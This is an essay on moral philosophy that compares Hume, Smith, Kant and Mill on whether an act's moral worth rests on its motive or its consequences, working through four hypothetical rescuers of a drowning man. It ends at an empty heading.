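# Does the moral worth of an action depend on its consequences or on the agent's motive? Mill's distinction between the rule of action and the motive

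## The question and the terms it turns on

Moral philosophers judge actions, people and outcomes, and they have disagreed for centuries about how these judgements fit together, including whether an act's moral standing depends on its consequences or on the motive behind it. The modern dispute runs from David Hume and Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the rule that makes acts right is distinct from the motive for doing them. Philosophers still argue about whether he was justified in separating them.

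In each of four cases, someone on a riverbank sees a man drowning. The dutiful rescuer believes she ought to help, dives in and brings him out alive. The paid rescuer dives in because he expects a reward, and he also brings the man out alive. The failed rescuer has the same sense of duty as the dutiful one and swims just as hard, but the current is stronger and both the rescuer and the man drown. The torturing rescuer, based on a case that a critic put to Mill, recognises the man as an enemy and pulls him out to torture him.

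The dutiful and paid rescuers do the same thing with the same result, for different reasons. The dutiful and failed rescuers differ only in the current and the outcome. The paid and torturing rescuers both succeed, and neither is thinking of duty, but only the second intends to torture the man afterwards. So anyone who judges two of the cases differently can work out why by looking at how they differ.

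### What "a good act" can mean

It is natural to ask whether each of the four was a good act, but the question is hard to answer because "good" is ambiguous here. In his introductory book *Ethics*, the American moral philosopher Frankena (1973) remarked that people often call an action good when they mean that it was right. He thought this a misuse and suggested that a "good action" is properly one with a good motive or one with good consequences.

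That makes three questions: whether the act was right, whether the agent deserves credit for it, and whether the outcome was good. They roughly match Frankena's general classification of moral language. Judgements of obligation classify actions as right, wrong or obligatory. Judgements of moral value are about people and their motives, intentions and traits of character. Judgements of nonmoral value are about nearly everything else, from cars to forms of government. The judgement that a drowning man's survival is good belongs to this last group, because his survival would be just as good if the current had washed him onto a sandbank and nobody deserved credit for it.

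Someone can answer the three questions differently without contradiction, for instance by calling the failed rescuer a hero and the result a disaster. Ordinary speech also allows an act to be right without earning its agent credit. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, notes that people commonly speak of doing the right thing for the wrong reason, which would make no sense if a bad reason always made the act wrong. But he thinks common sense is divided, since some people also feel that informing on a fugitive out of revenge is wrong when informing out of public spirit would be right. Distinguishing the questions therefore answers none of them. Most of the dispute is about whether the answer to one depends on the answer to another, which remains open.

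### Motive and intention

A motive is the desire or feeling that moves someone to act, such as duty, pity or the hope of pay. An intention is what the agent sets out to do, including the chosen means and end.

Intending something is different from expecting, risking or causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of killing. A person can intend and try to kill without killing anyone, and can kill by accident without intending to. Similarly, the failed rescuer intends and attempts a rescue but does not succeed.

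Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a mother named Carol notices that some meat is rotten but does not want to buy more. She feeds it to her children, hoping it will not make them sick, and they get sick. In the usual sense of the word, Carol did not intend their sickness, because it was neither her goal nor her means of reaching it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used "intended" more broadly, to include every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable. In his sense, Carol intended the sickness if she thought it likely.

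Applied to the riverbank, the two terms give this:

| Rescuer | Motive | Intention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful | Sense of duty | To get the man out alive | He lives |
| Paid | Hope of reward | To get the man out alive and so collect the reward | He lives |
| Failed | Sense of duty | To get the man out alive | Both drown |
| Torturing | Hatred | To get the man out alive and then torture him | He lives, in his enemy's hands |

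All four rescuers immediately aim to get the man out of the water alive. They differ in their reasons for doing so or in their further aims, and here motive and intention become harder to tell apart. The paid rescuer wants the reward, so it is part of his motive, but he also sets out to get it, so it is part of his intention. Philosophers classify such aims differently, and some use "motive" simply to mean the end that a person intends. If someone claims that motives have no bearing on whether an act is right, it matters a good deal whether the plan to torture counts as part of the torturing rescuer's motive or as part of what he is doing.

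### Rightness and moral worth

Rightness is an act's standing as obligatory, permissible or wrong. On Sverdlik's account, once all the relevant considerations are in, every particular act falls into exactly one of three categories: the agent must do it, must not do it, or is free to do it or not. He calls acts in the last category "merely permissible". In everyday use, "right" covers both what a person must do and what she may do, so calling a rescue from a river with a strong current "right" leaves open whether it was required. The dutiful rescuer believes that she has to dive in, while a bystander might think that the rescuer was free to stay on the bank and went beyond what duty required. The rescuer's motive is the same whichever of them is correct, because it depends on what she believes.

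The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defines the moral worth of an act as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it, or to which it speaks well of her. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives the example of two people who donate equally to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. She says the donations are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve the same praise.

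A crowd on the bank might well cheer the rescuer who plans to torture the man he saves, but since they don't know his plans, their cheering is no evidence that his act has moral worth. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) distinguishes a merely right act, which happens to conform to the correct moral theory, from a morally worthy act, for which the agent merits credit, and notes that nearly everyone in the debate agrees that nobody earns such credit by accident. They disagree about what makes an act non-accidental.

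This idea differs from two related ones. Mill used the "worth of the agent" to mean how good a person's character is overall, and a mostly selfish man can still do one thing that is greatly to his credit. Kant used "moral worth" more narrowly, only for acts done from duty, so in his sense an act of pure kindness lacks moral worth however much people admire it.

The failed rescuer is hard to place in much of this literature because philosophers usually discuss moral worth as something that right acts have, and whether her dive was right is disputed. If it was not right, then either a person can earn credit for an act that was not right, or she earns none for the dive itself and people admire her for something else, perhaps her courage. Defining moral worth as credit for an act, whether or not the act was right, at least leaves both possibilities open.

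### Two families of theory

Consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its consequences are. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes the simplest version as having one basic principle, which is to act on every occasion so as to maximise the amount of good in the world. This principle leaves open what is good. Consequentialists have proposed pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, knowledge, beauty and friendship, and some have added fairness or virtue.

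The standard criterion is that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Write V(x) for all the good that would result from doing x, minus all the bad. Then:

x is right if and only if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every act y that the agent could do instead.

An act x is obligatory if V(x) is strictly greater than the value of every alternative, and wrong if some alternative has a higher value. The sign "≥" allows for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the right act must produce a greater net amount of good than any alternative. Taken literally, this makes neither act right when two tie for best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any of the tied acts would be right, and Frankena gets the same result by requiring "at least as great a balance of good over evil".

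By this comparative criterion, an act is right exactly when no available alternative would have a better outcome. Suppose a rope lies on the bank and throwing it would save the man just as surely. Diving in would then be wrong, even if both people came out alive, because throwing the rope would have spared the rescuer the cold and the danger. When every option is terrible, the least terrible is right. So even for a consequentialist, "the act was right" and "the outcome was good" are different claims.

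Which consequences go into V also matters. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia article, gives the example of someone who pulls an infant from a pond, only for the infant to grow up to be the next Hitler. On an actual-consequence view, V measures what really happens, including harm nobody could have predicted. On an expected-consequence view, V measures what was likely given the agent's evidence, and the rescuer at the pond had every reason to expect to save a life. The choice between these views hardly matters for the dutiful rescuer, but it matters a great deal for the failed rescuer.

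The formula has no term for the agent's state of mind, and the agent does not need to have the formula in mind. It is a standard, or in Mill's phrase a rule of action, which an act meets or fails to meet whether or not anyone applies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. A standard is different from a method for making decisions, and a consequentialist can recommend whichever method works best, which for a rescuer on a riverbank is unlikely to be calculation.

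Utilitarianism is the version of consequentialism that counts only happiness. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, counted everyone's happiness equally, including the agent's. Mill took happiness to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. His formula, that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", is looser than the modern criterion. Read literally, it makes rightness a matter of degree and bases it on what an act tends to do, whereas under the modern criterion an act is either right or not.

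Deontology, from the Greek word for duty, is the view that some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the value of their consequences. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. On the simple criterion above, the surgeon should operate if doing so really would save the five at the loss of only one. Most deontologists say that he must not, even then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about whether the wrong lies in what the agent intends, in what he does and causes, or in the two together. A deontologist therefore need not judge acts by their motives.

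Students tend to learn that Kantians look at motives and utilitarians look at results, a contrast that Arpaly calls a "classroom cliché" and thinks false. Quotations that seem to support it are easy to find. Kant wrote, in a passage that *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (2010) reproduces, that the moral worth of an act done from duty lies in its maxim, the principle on which the agent decided to act, and "not in the purpose to be attained by it". Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that "the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the action". The history of the dispute shows where the contrast misleads, but the quotations already give some reason to doubt it, because Kant is writing about moral worth and Mill about rightness, and the words quoted from Mill are only part of his sentence.

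## Hume, Smith and Kant place merit in the motive, 1740 to 1797

In 1740, David Hume argued that people who praise an act are really praising the motive behind it. Adam Smith agreed in 1759 and thought that nobody had ever said otherwise. In 1785, Kant wrote that the worth of an act lies in its maxim. All three placed merit in the agent's mind, but they disagreed about which motives deserve it. Kant distinguished most clearly between earning merit and merely doing what duty requires.

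### Hume's circle

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume sets out to explain why people respect property and repay debts. He begins by considering praise. The "external performance has no merit", he writes, and people attend to what someone does only because they cannot look directly into her mind and must take the act as a sign of her motive.

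Hume's evidence comes from the way people withdraw blame. Suppose a man on a riverbank makes no move to help someone in the water, and the crowd thinks him callous. Then they learn that he was desperate to dive in but had his foot trapped under a root. On Hume's account, they take back their blame and esteem him as much as if he had made the rescue.

From there the argument runs in four steps:

1. An act is virtuous only if a virtuous motive produced it.
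2. Nobody can do an act out of regard for its virtue unless the act is already virtuous.
3. Suppose that regard for the act's virtue were the very motive that made it virtuous. The act would then have to be virtuous before it had the motive that makes it so.
4. That is a circle, so whatever motive first makes an act virtuous must be something other than regard for its virtue.

Hume concluded that no act can be morally good unless human nature contains some motive for it "distinct from the sense of its morality". People blame a father who neglects his child because it shows a lack of natural affection. They admire a man who comforts strangers because his conduct shows humanity. Any thought he has of its merit is secondary.

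Hume accepted that people sometimes act from duty alone. He thought that a man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and do grateful things anyway, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. This makes the dutiful rescuer look second-best. Hume would most admire a rescuer who dives in because she cannot bear to watch a man drown, and none of the four rescuers has that motive.

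Hume applies the circle to justice. He imagines that someone has lent him money and now wants it back. "It would be dishonest to keep it" is a good reason to repay for anyone brought up in a civilised society, but it cannot be the original reason, because the honesty of repaying has to come from some earlier motive. Hume considers three candidates and rejects them all. Self-interest, left to itself, produces injustice. Concern for the public cannot explain why a secret loan must be repaid, since the public has no stake in it, and most people who pay their debts are not thinking about anything so remote. Kindness to the lender fails too, because he may be an enemy, or a miser with no use for the money. Finding no natural motive, Hume concludes that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions.

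Hume's argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which is plausible as a claim about merit. But he also applies it to duty, saying that if natural affection were not a duty, caring for one's children could not be a duty either. That is a much stronger claim, and it is not obvious why the dutiful rescuer should accept it. She can explain why she ought to dive in without mentioning anyone's motive, since a man is drowning and she can swim. If those facts are enough to make the rescue her duty, she can act from duty without circular reasoning.

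Korsgaard (1989), in *Kant's Analysis of Obligation*, recasts Hume's argument as a dilemma about rightness. Saying that right actions are the ones good people do because they are right does not tell us which actions are right. We could hold that motives make acts right, but then the motives must be something like affection or humanity. Or we could keep duty as the main moral motive and identify right acts in some way that does not depend on motives. Earlier rationalists chose the second option, insisting that rightness simply belongs to certain acts and that reason perceives it there. Korsgaard thinks Kant could not follow them because he did not allow himself to assume that reason can find moral principles in the nature of things.

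### Smith on success and failure

If merit depends on the motive, a rescuer who acts from duty and fails should get as much credit as one who acts from duty and succeeds. Smith accepted this in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) and then asked why people do not feel that way.

Smith divided an action into the "intention or affection of the heart", the bodily movement and the consequences. The movement cannot deserve praise or blame, because a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots another man both pull a trigger. Consequences are an even less suitable basis for praise or blame, because they depend on fortune. An agent is responsible only for the consequences he intended, or for those that show something good or bad in his intention. Smith did not distinguish motive from intention here, and he hardly needed to for his purposes.

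Smith thought that everybody agrees in the abstract that merit lies in the motive, but that hardly anybody's feelings conform to this. People say they are as grateful to a friend who tried to get them a job as to one who got it, but even the most generous feel slightly more for the friend who succeeded. Under criminal law, a thief caught with his hand in someone's pocket suffered only disgrace, but he would have been executed if he had taken the handkerchief. Smith also describes a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without looking. If it kills someone, he can be executed under the old law of Scotland. If it hits nobody, hanging him would seem monstrous, though he has been just as reckless.

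In Smith's psychological explanation, gratitude and resentment respond to whatever causes pleasure or pain, which is why people are briefly angry at a stone that hurts them. But these feelings are fully satisfied only if the cause can itself feel and has acted from a design that people approve of or resent. A failed attempt to help has the right design but produces no pleasure, so it arouses less gratitude. The drowned man's family might honour the failed rescuer for the rest of their lives and still feel less grateful to her than if she had saved him.

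Smith called this an "irregularity of sentiment", but he also thought it useful. If people resented bad intentions as fiercely as bad deeds, every court would become an inquisition into private thoughts. And if good intentions earned full applause, people might be content to wish the world well. He imagines asking a man of noble sentiments who has never done anything for anyone, "What have you done?" Someone who tried hard and failed can console himself that events outside his control should not lower the esteem due to him, and humane people will try to see him as they would have if he had succeeded.

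So for Smith the failed and dutiful rescuers have equal merit, and the difference in people's feelings is an error with good effects. But he did not quite stick to this view. He wrote that a general whom jealous ministers keep from winning a great victory "still wanted the actual merit of having performed a great action", where "wanted" means "lacked". If Smith was doing more than reporting how the general feels, he made merit depend partly on success. He also offered little argument for his maxim beyond the point about fortune and his confidence that everyone accepts it.

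### Kant's good will

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens with the claim that nothing in the world, or even outside it, is good without limitation except a good will. He argues for this by going through the alternatives. Intelligence and courage are usually good, but a person with a bad will can use them to do great harm. Power, wealth and health can make people arrogant. Self-control, which the ancients praised unconditionally, makes a villain more dangerous and, Kant adds, more abominable. Even happiness is not good without limitation, because an impartial spectator takes no satisfaction when someone with no trace of a good will prospers.

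Kant says that a good will is the highest good and the condition on which other goods depend, though it need not be the whole good. He means a will that does right, as Velleman puts it, rather than one that produces good results.

Kant imagines a person of good will whom bad luck or a "stepmotherly nature" has left with no power to carry out her aims, so that even her greatest effort achieves nothing. Her good will would still "shine like a jewel for itself", he writes, with its full worth intact. He compares usefulness to the jewel's setting, which makes it easier to handle and attracts people who are not yet connoisseurs. Kant had separate views about which bad results a person must answer for, but on this account no result increases or reduces the worth of a good will.

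Kant adds the condition that the will must summon every means in its power, not merely wish for the result. The failed rescuer meets this condition if she did all she could, but a bystander who stood on the bank hoping hard for the man's survival does not. It is less clear whether a rescuer who dived in without noticing a rope at her feet meets it. Perhaps she used every means she knew of, but a more careful person would have looked.

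Kant admitted that it seems strange to value a will without regard to its usefulness, and he worried that the idea might be a "high-flown fantasy", so he tried to support it with an argument about what reason is for. He assumed that in a living being each instrument serves the purpose it suits best. If nature had meant human beings to be happy, he argued, instinct would have guided them far more reliably than reason does, and people who devote their reason to enjoying life often end up less content. Reason's purpose must therefore be to produce a good will. This argument works only if nature assigns purposes to human faculties. A reader who doubts that is left with the judgement about the jewel, which many people share, at least when they think about the failed rescuer and not about the drowned man.

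### The shopkeeper, the man who wants to die and the philanthropist

Kant examines duty to find out what a good will consists in. He sets aside acts contrary to duty and compares acts done from duty with acts that merely conform to it.

Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the customers are "honestly served" and that the pricing conforms with duty, but that the shopkeeper has acted only for his own advantage. His act therefore has no moral worth, in Kant's narrow sense of the phrase. Kant does not consider it wrong, though, since he has just set aside every act that conflicts with duty. The paid rescuer likewise does what duty requires, but for a reason that earns him no esteem.

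Most people look after their own lives because they want to live. Kant thinks that looking after one's life is also a duty, but that ordinary caution about one's health has no moral worth. He does find moral content in the maxim of a man who has lost all love of life through misfortune and wishes for death, but stays alive because he believes he must.

Readers have found the last case hardest to accept. Some people are so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain. Kant calls their kindness amiable and says it deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He then imagines that grief overwhelms one of them, so that he can still help people but their suffering no longer moves him. If he tears himself out of this state and helps anyway, from duty alone, his act has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also considers a man who is cold by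 temperament, and says his dutiful kindness has a higher worth than any a good-natured temperament could give.

Hume's ranking is almost exactly the reverse. He treats the humane man as the model of virtue, and the man who acts from duty as making up for something he lacks. Kant thinks the humane man's temperament "fortunately" leads him to do what duty requires, but might not always do so. Kant's preface gives the same general reason for distrusting motives other than duty, which produce lawful acts now and then but often produce unlawful ones.

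*Kant on Moral Worth* (Simmons 1989) quotes Friedrich Schiller's joke that a man who enjoys helping his friends had better learn to despise them. The joke is probably unfair to Kant. Korsgaard points out that Kant removes the sympathy from his example of a philanthropist so that the motive of duty will be easy to see. On her reading, someone can enjoy helping and still act from duty, as long as she would have helped without the enjoyment. Kant's wording does invite Schiller's interpretation, since he writes that the philanthropist's act first has its worth only when the sympathy has gone. But the philanthropist had previously been acting from sympathy alone, so the sentence fits Korsgaard's reading too.

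### Why the worth lies in the maxim

Kant next argues that the worth of a dutiful act comes from its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. It cannot come from the purpose, he says, because the grieving philanthropist and his former self both aim to help people in distress. Nor can it come from the effect, which could have had another cause. A change in the current, for example, might have saved the drowning man without anyone's will being involved.

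Korsgaard explains how two people can share a purpose but differ in their maxims. A maxim usually has the form "I will do A in order to achieve P", but the agent also has a reason for adopting P, which gives her a further maxim behind the first. The sympathetic person and the dutiful person both want the man out of the river for his sake. The sympathetic person makes helping his purpose because he finds it pleasant, while the dutiful person makes it hers because she sees another person's need as calling for help.

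Kant calls this claim about maxims his second proposition, though he never labels a first. A note in the English edition suggests that the first is that only acts done from duty have moral worth. Kahn, in *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth*, instead proposes the opening line of Kant's book, about the good will. The third proposition is that duty is the necessity of acting from respect for the law.

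Kant has ruled out every purpose that depends on the agent's inclinations, so he thinks only the bare idea of lawfulness is left to guide the will. From this he derives the principle that a person should act only on maxims that she could also will as universal laws, which he later calls the categorical imperative. His example is a man in difficulties who considers making a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in difficulties made such promises, nobody would believe them and promising would become impossible. The man therefore cannot will that everyone lie as he does, even though he can will his own lie.

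If this derivation works, it gives Kant an answer to Hume. The agent who wants to do her duty no longer faces an empty question, because she can use the test to identify which maxims to reject, and then reject them because duty forbids them. Korsgaard thinks the main achievement of the first part of the book is that Kant derives a principle with content from the idea of acting from duty. Hegel later objected that the principle has no content. The promise example is some evidence against him, but it is among the most favourable cases Kant could have chosen, since promising is a practice that depends on trust.

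### Whether a bad motive can spoil the maxim

Kant's test makes it harder to separate the shopkeeper's motive from the rightness of what he does. The test applies to maxims, and a maxim includes the agent's end, so changing the end changes the maxim and could change the result. The reason someone acts might therefore affect whether she acts rightly.

Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, counts motives as relevant to rightness if a type of act can be, for example, permissible when one person does it from one motive but wrong when another does it from a different motive, and the difference in motive is what makes it wrong. For Kant, the question is whether pulling a man out of a river could be such an act.

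If the paid rescuer's maxim is "I will help people in danger only when I expect a reward", he could not easily will it as a universal law, because he might one day be drowning with no money. The maxim therefore fails Kant's universal-law test. Yet Kant plainly thinks that a self-interested act can conform to duty, so failing the test cannot by itself make the act wrong.

A natural repair is to count an act as conforming to duty if someone with an acceptable maxim would have done the same thing. This gives the right result for the shopkeeper and the paid rescuer, but it helps less with the rescuer who intends torture. Someone with an acceptable maxim would certainly have pulled the man out of the water, but no one with an acceptable maxim would have pulled him out to torture him, and it is unclear which of these is "the same thing". The repair works only if we first decide how much of the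 rescuer's plan is part of the act.

The wording of a maxim matters just as much. *How Reason Causes Action*, a chapter on Kantian moral psychology, gives the example of always keeping one's promises from self-interest, a selfish maxim that seems to pass the test because we can easily conceive of a world in which everybody followed it. So a maxim can pass without giving the act any moral worth, which fits what Kant says about the shopkeeper. But the paid rescuer's maxim failed solely because it contained the word "only", and it is not obvious how anyone could establish whether that word belonged there. Mandle, in *Maxims*, concedes that Kant's account of maxims "remains obscure", and holds that people have limited access even to their own.

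Interpreters have tried to settle the matter by asking what the categorical imperative is for. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, distinguishes its use as a decision procedure from its use as a standard of rightness. Someone who reads it only as a procedure can let the agent examine her whole maxim, including her ends, without claiming that those ends make the act right or wrong. Timmons believes that contemporary Kantians have misunderstood how motive and rightness are related, according to the University of Arizona's description of *Significance and System*, his book of essays on Kant's ethics.

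In lines that Edwards quotes from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes duties of virtue, each of which prescribes an end, from ethical duties that concern only the form of willing. His example of the latter is that an act in conformity with duty "must also be done from duty". If that is an ethical duty, the shopkeeper has neglected a duty after all, although his customers have no complaint. The most defensible reading is probably that his fair pricing is right even though his reason for it falls short of what ethics asks. Whether a thoroughly malicious end could make an outwardly correct act wrong is much harder to settle from what Kant wrote.

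### Dying to save others

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considers a man who risks his life to save people from a shipwreck and finally loses it. Kant says that most people would regard this as meritorious, and that it also counts as duty in one respect. But he thinks their esteem for it is much weakened, because the man seems to have infringed a duty to himself.

Kant does not mention whether the passengers survived, and his reservation about the rescue has nothing to do with its success. He ranks dying for one's country higher, though he doubts whether anyone has a perfect duty to volunteer for it. He most esteems someone who accepts death rather than break a strict duty. His example, from the Roman poet Juvenal, is a witness who refuses to commit perjury although a tyrant threatens him with torture.

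Kant is cool here partly because he is discussing how to educate children, and he does not want teachers to fill their pupils' heads with stories of noble exploits. He thinks such stories produce people who admire extraordinary greatness and excuse themselves from everyday obligations.

Kant returned to the subject in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he argues that killing oneself violates a duty to oneself. He then lists some hard questions, including whether it is self-murder to plunge into certain death to save one's country, as Curtius did. According to Roman legend, Curtius rode fully armed into a chasm that had opened in the Forum, and so saved the city. Kant also asks whether deliberate martyrdom for the good of mankind should count as heroic. He answers neither question.

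The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself* cites both books for the view that people owe it to themselves not to kill themselves even to save others. Neither passage is that firm, since one reports a weakened esteem and the other is only a question. Kant also said in his lectures on ethics that a death is suicide when the person intends to destroy himself. He said that soldiers who fall in battle are victims of fate, not suicides, and he called a man who defends himself and his companions to the death "noble and high-minded".

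By that standard the failed rescuer did nothing of the kind. She risked her life but hoped to keep it, as the man at the shipwreck presumably did, so any duty she violated was a duty not to take such risks. Curtius is a harder case because in the legend the sacrifice itself saves the city, and he can hardly have intended the sacrifice without intending to die. His motive was as good as a motive could be, so if Kant would still have condemned him, it would have been for his intention.

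## Mill's reply in Utilitarianism, 1861

Kant asked what makes a will good, while the English utilitarians wanted a test for telling right acts from wrong ones. They soon had to explain that a person can act rightly without thinking about the test, and they had been doing so for sixty years when Mill published *Utilitarianism* in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861.

### Standard and motive before Mill

William Godwin, a political philosopher and novelist, drew the distinction to defend himself. Readers had taken his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) to mean that people should always act from a reasoned benevolence towards everybody, and a clergyman named Samuel Parr had preached against the idea. In an 1801 pamphlet that *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives* quotes, Godwin replied by separating "the motive from which a virtuous action is to arise"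 from the criterion that shows whether it is virtuous. He wrote that motives are feelings, passions and habits, and that nobody can act without feeling, but that we have to look at an act's effects to find out whether it is virtuous. Godwin admitted that he had focused so much on the criterion that he had neglected ordinary motives. He now thought it good for a man to look after his wife and children before strangers, and to do so out of affection.

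Jeremy Bentham had already argued, in 1789, that no kind of motive is bad in itself. On Sverdlik's reading, he thought that one motive can lead to very different acts because people's circumstances and beliefs differ. Self-preservation may make someone kill in one situation and save a life in another, and two people who both want to do God's will may disagree about what it is. Benevolence can also be narrow, and may then help a family at everyone else's expense. Bentham ranked revenge among the worst motives, yet he noted that it can prompt a useful prosecution. If good motives can lead to harm and bad ones to benefit, someone who judges acts by their effects has little reason to judge them by their motives as well.

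The legal philosopher John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), went further and argued that in most cases the general good ought not to be a person's motive. He reasoned that people know their own interests far better than anyone else's. If they neglected their own affairs to pursue other people's, they would manage everybody's interests badly, and the general good would shrink, because it is only the sum of what individuals enjoy. A man who digs or spins for a living is thinking of his wages, but he still adds to the stock of goods. Austin wrote that no sound utilitarian ever supposed that a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to the common weal".

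In a square-bracketed passage of the printed lecture, possibly a later addition, Austin also holds that a social motive makes a good act better and a bad act less bad, though only "secondarily". His reason is that each act is a sample of a course of conduct, which the person's motives help to determine.

Mill first addressed the matter in an 1838 essay on Bentham. Daniel Jacobson (2008), in *Utilitarianism without Consequentialism*, quotes Mill's complaint there that Bentham treated the moral view of actions and characters "as if it were the sole one". Mill thought that every action has three aspects. It is right or wrong depending on its foreseeable consequences. It may also be beautiful, so that people admire it, or lovable, so that they warm to the person who did it. Its beauty and lovableness depend on the qualities it is evidence of.

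His example is Brutus, the Roman who sentenced his own sons to death for conspiring against the republic. Mill judged the sentence right because it enforced a law essential to Rome's freedom against men who were certainly guilty. He also found it admirable, because it showed rare patriotism, courage and self-control, but saw nothing lovable in it. If one of the sons had joined the plot out of affection for the other, Mill added, his act would have been lovable, though neither moral nor admirable.

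The three aspects fit the riverbank case well because they let us judge each rescuer without deciding which one performed "the good act". The paid rescuer's act is right but has little else to recommend it. The dutiful rescuer's act is right and admirable. Hume's favourite, the rescuer who cannot bear to watch a man drown, does something right and lovable.

### Sacrifice and what it is for

The second chapter of *Utilitarianism* is mostly a series of replies to objections. Some critics, among them the essayist Thomas Carlyle, scorned the pursuit of happiness and said that people became noble by learning to do without it. Mill agrees that people can do without happiness, since most of mankind have no choice and heroes and martyrs give it up willingly. But he argues that a sacrifice "must be for some end; it is not its own end". If the critics reply that its end is virtue, Mill asks whether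 the martyr would still go through with it if he believed that it would spare nobody else a similar sacrifice, and he plainly expects the answer to be no. He thinks that someone who renounces happiness for any purpose other than adding to the happiness of others deserves no more admiration than an ascetic sitting on a pillar.

Mill still called the readiness to make sacrifices "the highest virtue which can be found in man", as long as the world is so badly arranged that a person can sometimes serve others best by giving up everything. He denied only that the sacrifice is itself a good, and he considered it wasted if it does not "increase, or tend to increase" the total of happiness.

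The failed rescuer's dive did not increase happiness, since two people died instead of one. Whether it tended to increase happiness depends on the meaning of "tend", which is disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill reports. J. O. Urmson argued in 1953 that only kinds of act have tendencies, since a single act just has the consequences it has. On his reading, attempts to save drowning people may tend to increase happiness even though this one ended badly. According to the entry, however, Bentham applied the word to individual acts, meaning the balance of their good and bad consequences, and Mill probably followed him when he stated the utilitarian principle. But in Mill's sentence about sacrifice, Bentham's usage would make the words "or tend to increase" redundant. Mill presumably added them to avoid calling every failed sacrifice a waste.

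Mill's remarks on honour are harder to apply to the failed rescuer. He gives "all honour" to people who give up their own enjoyment and thereby "contribute worthily" to the world's happiness, and he compares those who give it up for some other purpose to the ascetic. The rescuer had the right purpose but contributed nothing, so she belongs to neither group.

### The rule of action and the motive

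Other critics said the utilitarian standard was too high because it required people always to act in order to promote the general interests of society. Mill answered that this was to "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". The purpose of ethics, he argued, is to establish what people's duties are, or how to identify them, and no system of ethics requires that people act only from a feeling of duty. He wrote that "ninety-nine hundredths" of actions are done from other motives, and rightly so if the rule of duty does not condemn them.

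Mill then made a stronger claim than his reply required. He wrote that the objection was all the more unfair because utilitarians had insisted more than almost any other moralists that the motive has no bearing on the morality of an action, though it has much to do with "the worth of the agent". A man who saves someone from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. A man who betrays a friend's trust is guilty of a crime, even if he does it to serve another friend to whom he owes more.

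Mill was answering people who found utilitarianism too demanding, and he mentions no Kantian here. He discusses Kant in the first and last chapters, where he addresses the test of universal law, not the good will. In the first, he says Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to show that there would be any contradiction in everyone's adopting wildly immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would want the consequences. In the last, he adds that the test makes sense only if it means acting on a rule that all rational beings could adopt with benefit to their collective interest.

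To meet the objection, Mill needed only to say that an act can be right without being done from duty or for the general good. That leaves open whether some motives, such as malice, make an act wrong. Sverdlik finds the passage unclear about why motives should never matter. Philosophers often argue on Mill's behalf that rightness depends on consequences and a motive is not a consequence, but Mill himself gives only two examples. The paid rescuer shows that a self-interested motive need not make a right act wrong, and the betrayer shows that a kind motive need not excuse a wrong act. These examples do not prove that no motive ever makes a difference. When a critic raised the case of the torturing rescuer, Mill answered in a footnote and based his reply on intention.

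The betrayer is a strange example for a utilitarian to choose. If the second friend's claim is greater, the betrayal might do more good than harm, and by the usual comparative criterion it would then be right. Mill seems to assume a rule against betraying trust. Priestley (1985), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, reads him roughly this way throughout: an act is wrong only if it breaks a rule whose general observance would produce more happiness than any alternative. But Mill wrote to the logician John Venn that an individual act's moral status depends on the utility of its own consequences, and that facts about the general class of acts are only evidence. According to the Stanford entry, the natural readings of what he wrote on this point conflict. The dispute hardly affects the question about motive, because Mill thinks the betrayer's loyalty to the second friend cannot make the betrayal right,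 whether it is condemned by a rule or by its particular consequences.

In the remaining hundredth of cases, where people do act from duty, Mill says they need not think about the world or society at large, because the good of the world is made up of the good of individuals. Even the most virtuous person usually has to think only of the people directly concerned, and to make sure that helping them doesn't violate anyone else's rights. The dutiful rescuer can therefore think only about the drowning man and the current. Only someone with the power to benefit the public on a large scale, perhaps one person in a thousand, has to consider public utility, and only when an action involves that power. The exception is when people abstain from acts such as lying. An intelligent person should then be aware that such acts would do general harm if people made a practice of them.

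Mill states the relation between standard and motive more exactly in *A System of Logic*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argues that happiness justifies all ends and ought to be their "controller", but is not itself the sole end. He accepts that some virtuous acts cause more pain than pleasure, but thinks they are justified because the world will be happier on the whole if people cultivate feelings that make them, in certain cases, "regardless of happiness".

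### The charge of coldness

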